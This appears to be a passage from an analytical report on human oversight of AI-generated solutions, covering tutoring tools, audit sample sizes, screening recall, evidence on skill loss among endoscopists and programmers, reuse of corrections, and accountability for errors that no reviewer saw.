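Supervision also takes time when nothing goes wrong. *BoilerSketch* (Dickey, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Purdue University for introductory computer science courses. A student types a question or draws a sketch on a tablet, and a model replies with a short explanation and a diagram. A teaching assistant can follow several of these conversations at once and step in to correct an answer, explain further or talk to the student in person.

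The software validates the code for each diagram before drawing it, but a valid diagram can still show the wrong tree or the wrong order of steps. The software does not flag these errors, so the assistant has to notice them while watching. Some of the teaching staff who tried the tool also worried that an answer could be broadly correct and still miss the student's misunderstanding. To catch that, the assistant would have to read the student's question closely as well as the diagram.

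Twenty teaching assistants and one instructional specialist tested BoilerSketch for 45 minutes, and 14 of the 21 rated it at least moderately useful for typical support tasks. They used it as students would, so the test did not cover supervision. Dickey and colleagues did not measure how often a teaching assistant would need to step in, how many students one teaching assistant could handle, or how many diagrams were correct.

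A future trial in a real lab will need to record the hours reviewers work as well as how often they intervene. Suppose a human assistant watches six conversations for two hours and corrects three of the 60 answers. The review load is 5% when measured by interventions, but the assistant still worked for two hours, because finding those three answers meant reading the other 57.

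## Evidence over time: what reliance on human repair does to systems and reviewers

A system that depends on human repair can get worse without anyone noticing. Its published accuracy can hide a weak solver, undetected errors can accumulate among the accepted solutions, reviewers can lose the skill to correct, and people can keep fixing the same mistake every term. Most of these problems take months or years to develop, so short trials are bad at revealing them.

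### Accuracy with and without the reviewer

In the abstract of their circuit paper, Chen and colleagues report that the pipeline solved 97.59% of the problems and Gemini alone solved 79.52%. The pipeline's figure includes a person's work, without which it solved 91.57%. The paper gives the intermediate figures in a table, but people tend to repeat the number in the abstract. An instructor who plans to run the pipeline unattended should expect about 91.57%, and perhaps less with an unfamiliar textbook.

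A combined figure is also slow to show that a solver has got worse. Suppose a new textbook doubles the solver's error rate from 20% to 40%. With the check and reviewer from the theory's worked example, final accuracy falls only from 94% to 89%, because the reviewer repairs most of the extra errors. Someone who tracks only final accuracy would miss that the review load has nearly doubled, from 22% to 39%.

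The remedy is to publish accuracy with and without a person, along with the review load. For the circuit trial, these figures are 76 of 83 correct without a person, 81 correct with one, and 30 problems that needed a person in some way. All three need measuring again when the solver, the problem set or the reviewer changes.

### How many accepted solutions to audit

A reviewer can guarantee only the cases they receive, and the system never hands over silent errors like the one in P 8.4-1. To find out how common these errors are, someone has to check a random sample of accepted solutions.

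Let s be the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. The chance that a random sample of n contains no wrong solution is (1 − s)^n. To be 95% confident that s is below 2%, the auditor needs a clean sample large enough that a system with s = 2% would produce one at most 5% of the time:

0.98^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n = 149

If n samples contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, so 150 error-free samples give a limit of 2%. An audit that allows one error needs 236 samples for the same limit.

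The circuit trial is much too small for this. Checking all 53 accepted solutions against the textbook's answers revealed one error, a rate of 1.9%, with an exact 95% interval from under 0.1% to about 10%. Even if there had been no errors, a sample of 53 could not have ruled out a rate of 5.5%. A course would have to pool its audits over several terms, and the pooled result applies only if the solver and the check stay the same. Utah's acne pilot would need 1,500 patients for its planned 10% sample to reach 150.

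A good system can easily fail such an audit. If the true rate is 1%, a sample of 149 contains at least one error 78% of the time. To have an 80% chance of a clean sample, the true rate must be around 0.15%. If an instructor finds one error, the system may still meet the 2% target, but the sample doesn't prove that it does.

The arithmetic also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor catches only half of them, 150 clean samples put the limit at 4%. Experiments on reviewers suggest missed errors are a real concern, so the auditor should solve the problem from the original figure before looking at the accepted solution.

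Simple random samples contain few errors to learn from. In Jarmak's example, a sample of 100 contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. It helps to sample the risky kinds of problem more heavily and then weight the results. Suppose a system has accepted 900 resistor networks and 100 amplifiers, and an auditor checks 75 of each, finding no errors in the networks and six in the amplifiers. The error rate is 4% in the sample but, after weighting, only about 0.8% across all accepted solutions. More usefully, 8% of the amplifier solutions checked are wrong, so the instructor may decide to send every amplifier to a person.

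### Studies that every screener missed

Combining several checks does not remove the need for an audit. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared ways of choosing studies for a review of how people interpret each other's gaze. Screeners first see only titles and abstracts. If a screener rejects a relevant study at this stage, the error goes unnoticed because nobody goes on to read the study.

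The review lead screened 1,131 records, and so did a team of four assistants and several AI models. The researchers sought the full text of every record kept in at least one of four screenings (the lead's, the team's and two by models), which left 209 records that nobody read in full. Of the 859 studies they could obtain and read, 316 belonged in the review.

The lead had kept 262 of the 316 studies, a recall of 83%, and the team had kept 260. By the same measure, the four screenings together have a recall of 100%, because the 316 include only studies that at least one of them had kept. A later run by GPT-5.4 kept 13 of the 209 rejected records. The researchers looked at those 13 again and found 11 clearly irrelevant, but they could not rule out the other two without reading them.

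The overlap between the two human screenings gives a rough estimate of how many relevant studies were missed. The team kept 212 of the lead's 262 relevant studies, or 81%. If it also kept 81% of all relevant studies, there were about 321, five more than were found in total. This assumes that the lead and the team made their mistakes independently. Some abstracts are probably unclear to everyone, so the true number could well be higher.

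An earlier step may have lost more relevant studies. Before the comparison began, the lead had removed 4,160 records by title alone, and nobody tested those decisions. If only 1% of them were wrong, the review lost about 42 relevant studies, and the lead's recall is 73% instead of 83%. Figalová and colleagues acknowledge this and call their figures "operational" recall. They recommend independently checking at least a sample of rejected records.

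### Endoscopists on days without AI

An audit can measure the solver and the check, but the reviewer may also change. A reviewer who approves nearly everything gets little practice at correcting. The longest-running debate about this is over colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, where the software was available on some days but not on others. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the results for colonoscopies without AI. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. These were not beginners, since each had done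 at least 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*

The study had no comparison group that never received the software. The patients, the season or the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The researchers suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the software, which would be a lapse of attention more than a loss of ability.

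A Norwegian trial found no such drop. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
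|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, so any loss may fade once people go back to working alone. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from the software and may never have relied on it. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real decline. The odds ratio for the experienced doctors, not adjusted for differences between patients, was 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or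 fewer procedures in the last phase, and two years of ordinary learning could have hidden some loss in that group.

Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. That study has the same weakness, since doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. The Polish result is a warning worth testing again, but it is not an established effect. Reviewers are in a similar position to the Polish doctors, who kept using the AI, so the most useful next study would repeat that design with a comparison group.

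### Programmers who practise with AI

Programming has randomised experiments, mostly on people who are still learning. Researchers at Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and let half of them use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, Lenharo reports. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs.

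*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) adds a test two days later. The 29 students with AI scored 0.89 on the coding task, against 0.69 for the 26 without it, but the group with AI remembered less of what they had written.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recall straight after the task | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Recall after 48 hours | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Neither group forgot much in two days. The whole difference between them was there at the start of that period, so the students with AI had learned less to begin with.

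*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from practice records in which users solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick retries. Users whose records showed this pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, or 6% of the average gain.

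Users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI showed no clear effect. Among the newest entrants to one of these contests, those who had moved further towards AI-style practice did slightly better, by roughly 0.16 problems on an average of 4.8. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds filter out people who let AI do their practice for them and keep those who use it to practise more. That is plausible, but the result among contestants loses statistical significance when the sample includes less active users. University coaching could also explain part of the difference. Good programmers also solve problems at the first attempt without AI, although Yao's checks suggest that skill does not fully explain the pattern.

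Other studies that Yao reviews show gains as well as losses. Call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. After a three-month experiment, senior patent lawyers who had worked with AI outperformed a control group on a task without it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but their scores were more often either poor or good. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated software (not AI) for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

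The evidence that AI can keep beginners from learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes experts forget. In a university course, this makes the teaching assistants a greater concern than the professor. An assistant who got through the circuits course with an AI tutor's help may never have learned to find a reversed current, and a few years of approving solutions won't teach them how. Anthropic's researchers, quoted in *Vibe Coding* (2026), similarly warn that junior engineers may not develop the skills they need to validate AI-written code.

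One good objection is that some lost skills stop mattering. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery could not open an abdomen when something went wrong. In time, the technology could handle many of those complications too. An instructor who can no longer solve three phasor equations by hand also loses little, because software does it better. But escalation sends people the cases that the technology has failed to settle, and for those the old skill still matters.

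The second objection is that reviewing is itself practice and might make people better at checking. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 95 engineers completed two surveys six months apart, and their reported work shifted modestly towards verification. The surveys did not measure whether the engineers had become better at it.

### Testing whether reviewers keep their skill

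None of these studies followed people whose job is to approve or correct a model's solutions. The closest is a four-week experiment by Rani and colleagues, described in Trattner's *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), in which people judged claims with AI help. They did better while they had the AI. Over the weeks, their accuracy before each session's help did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new items just after using the AI declined. The experiment had no comparison group without AI, so boredom could explain the decline as well as dependence could.

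Trattner separates two quantities that people often confuse. One is how much worse someone does when the tool is missing. The other is how earlier use of the tool, compared with some other kind of practice, changes what the person can later do without it. Suppose one group of teaching assistants spends a term reviewing AI solutions and another spends it solving problems by hand. At the end, the reviewers score 90% with the AI and 70% without it. That 20-point gap shows only that the AI is useful. If both groups solve new problems without the AI a month later, and the reviewers still score 70% while the group that solved problems by hand scores 80%, then reviewing was worse practice by ten points. Even this would not prove that the reviewers had lost skill, since both groups may have improved over the term.

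In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who lost access to AI after 10 to 15 minutes did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The researchers tested them straight after the session, so the effect could wear off by the next day. Work done with AI is also a poor guide to ability. For the logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), predictions based on people's scores with AI overestimated, on average, how well they did alone.

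An instructor can easily test a course's reviewers by slipping a few solutions with known errors into the queue each month and recording how many the assistants fix. If the fix rate fell on problems of equal difficulty, that would be direct evidence that the assistants were getting worse at correcting errors. Solving some problems unaided, perhaps the ones drawn for the audit, would also give the assistants practice.

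### What happens to a correction afterwards

When a reviewer corrects a solution, the correction usually improves only that solution. Similarly, the sentences that Chen and colleagues added to three amplifier problems to explain a labelled current help only with those problems, and the next amplifier problem will need its own.

A general instruction in the prompt would cover them all, but it needs testing on circuits that Gemini already reads correctly. Other corrections belong in the check. If a reviewer finds that ngspice gives the current through a source with the opposite sign, one line in the comparison script stops that false alarm from recurring. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* instead stores corrections in a memory, so that the model can reuse them on similar new cases.

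Good measurements of the gain are scarce. The closest example is the homework grading at Georgia Tech, where the detector's instructions were based on misreadings that experts had corrected. With the workflow, 37 more of 821 grades matched the experts' points in one trial and 73 more in the other, but it is unknown how much of that gain came from the instructions.

Corrections can also become training data. Chen and colleagues suggest further training as a way to improve the solver's reasoning, but they did not try it. The solver could learn the reviewers' mistakes. In the theory's example, the reviewer receives 220 cases, leaves 36 wrong solutions unrepaired and makes about one right solution wrong. About 17% of the reviewed solutions are then wrong, compared with 2.6% of the 780 that passed the check and were not reviewed. A developer who treats every reviewed solution as correct would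 be training on the less reliable set.

Requiring each corrected solution to pass the check again would remove many of these errors, but not silent errors, which pass the check. A solver trained on whatever passes may get better at producing them. Expert corrections can also be wrong. The physicists found that several of GPT-6 Astra's apparent errors were mistakes in their own solutions. Disputed cases should get a second, independent reviewer before anyone trains on them.

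Using corrected cases as tests is safer. Each one goes into a collection that the solver must work through again whenever someone changes the model or the prompt. The collection has to stay out of the training data, and the solver has to attempt each case more than once, because it may get a problem right on one run and fail it on the next. Figalová and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same instructions. Recall was nearly the same both times, but the two runs disagreed on 94 records, including 29 relevant studies that only one run kept.

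### Who is to blame for an error that nobody saw

Organisations often guard against errors by requiring a person to approve the machine's output. In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that this person can be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the blame the operator takes protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

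Ben Green makes a related argument about government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He argues that requiring oversight then does harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use. He proposes that agencies show evidence that the oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

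Silent errors fit this argument well. If a department's rules make an instructor responsible for every published solution, the instructor is responsible for P 8.4-1, even though the system never sent it to anyone for review. The same is true, less obviously, of a teaching assistant who has two minutes to check a solution that needs fifteen.

Reviewers should still have some accountability, because people take more care when they expect to answer for the result. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), a laboratory experiment with simulated flight tasks, found that people made fewer errors of this kind when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. A student with a wrong grade also needs someone who can explain the decision and change it, and may get no answer if nobody in particular has that duty.

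Jarmak's sensible rule is to assign responsibility only where control exists. A reviewer who approved a reversed source despite having the original figure, enough time and the power to reject the solution should be held responsible for that error. The system's designer should be held responsible for errors that never reached a reviewer and for a queue too long to read. This gives the designer a good reason to pay for the 150 audits, which are the only way to know how many errors never reached a reviewer.
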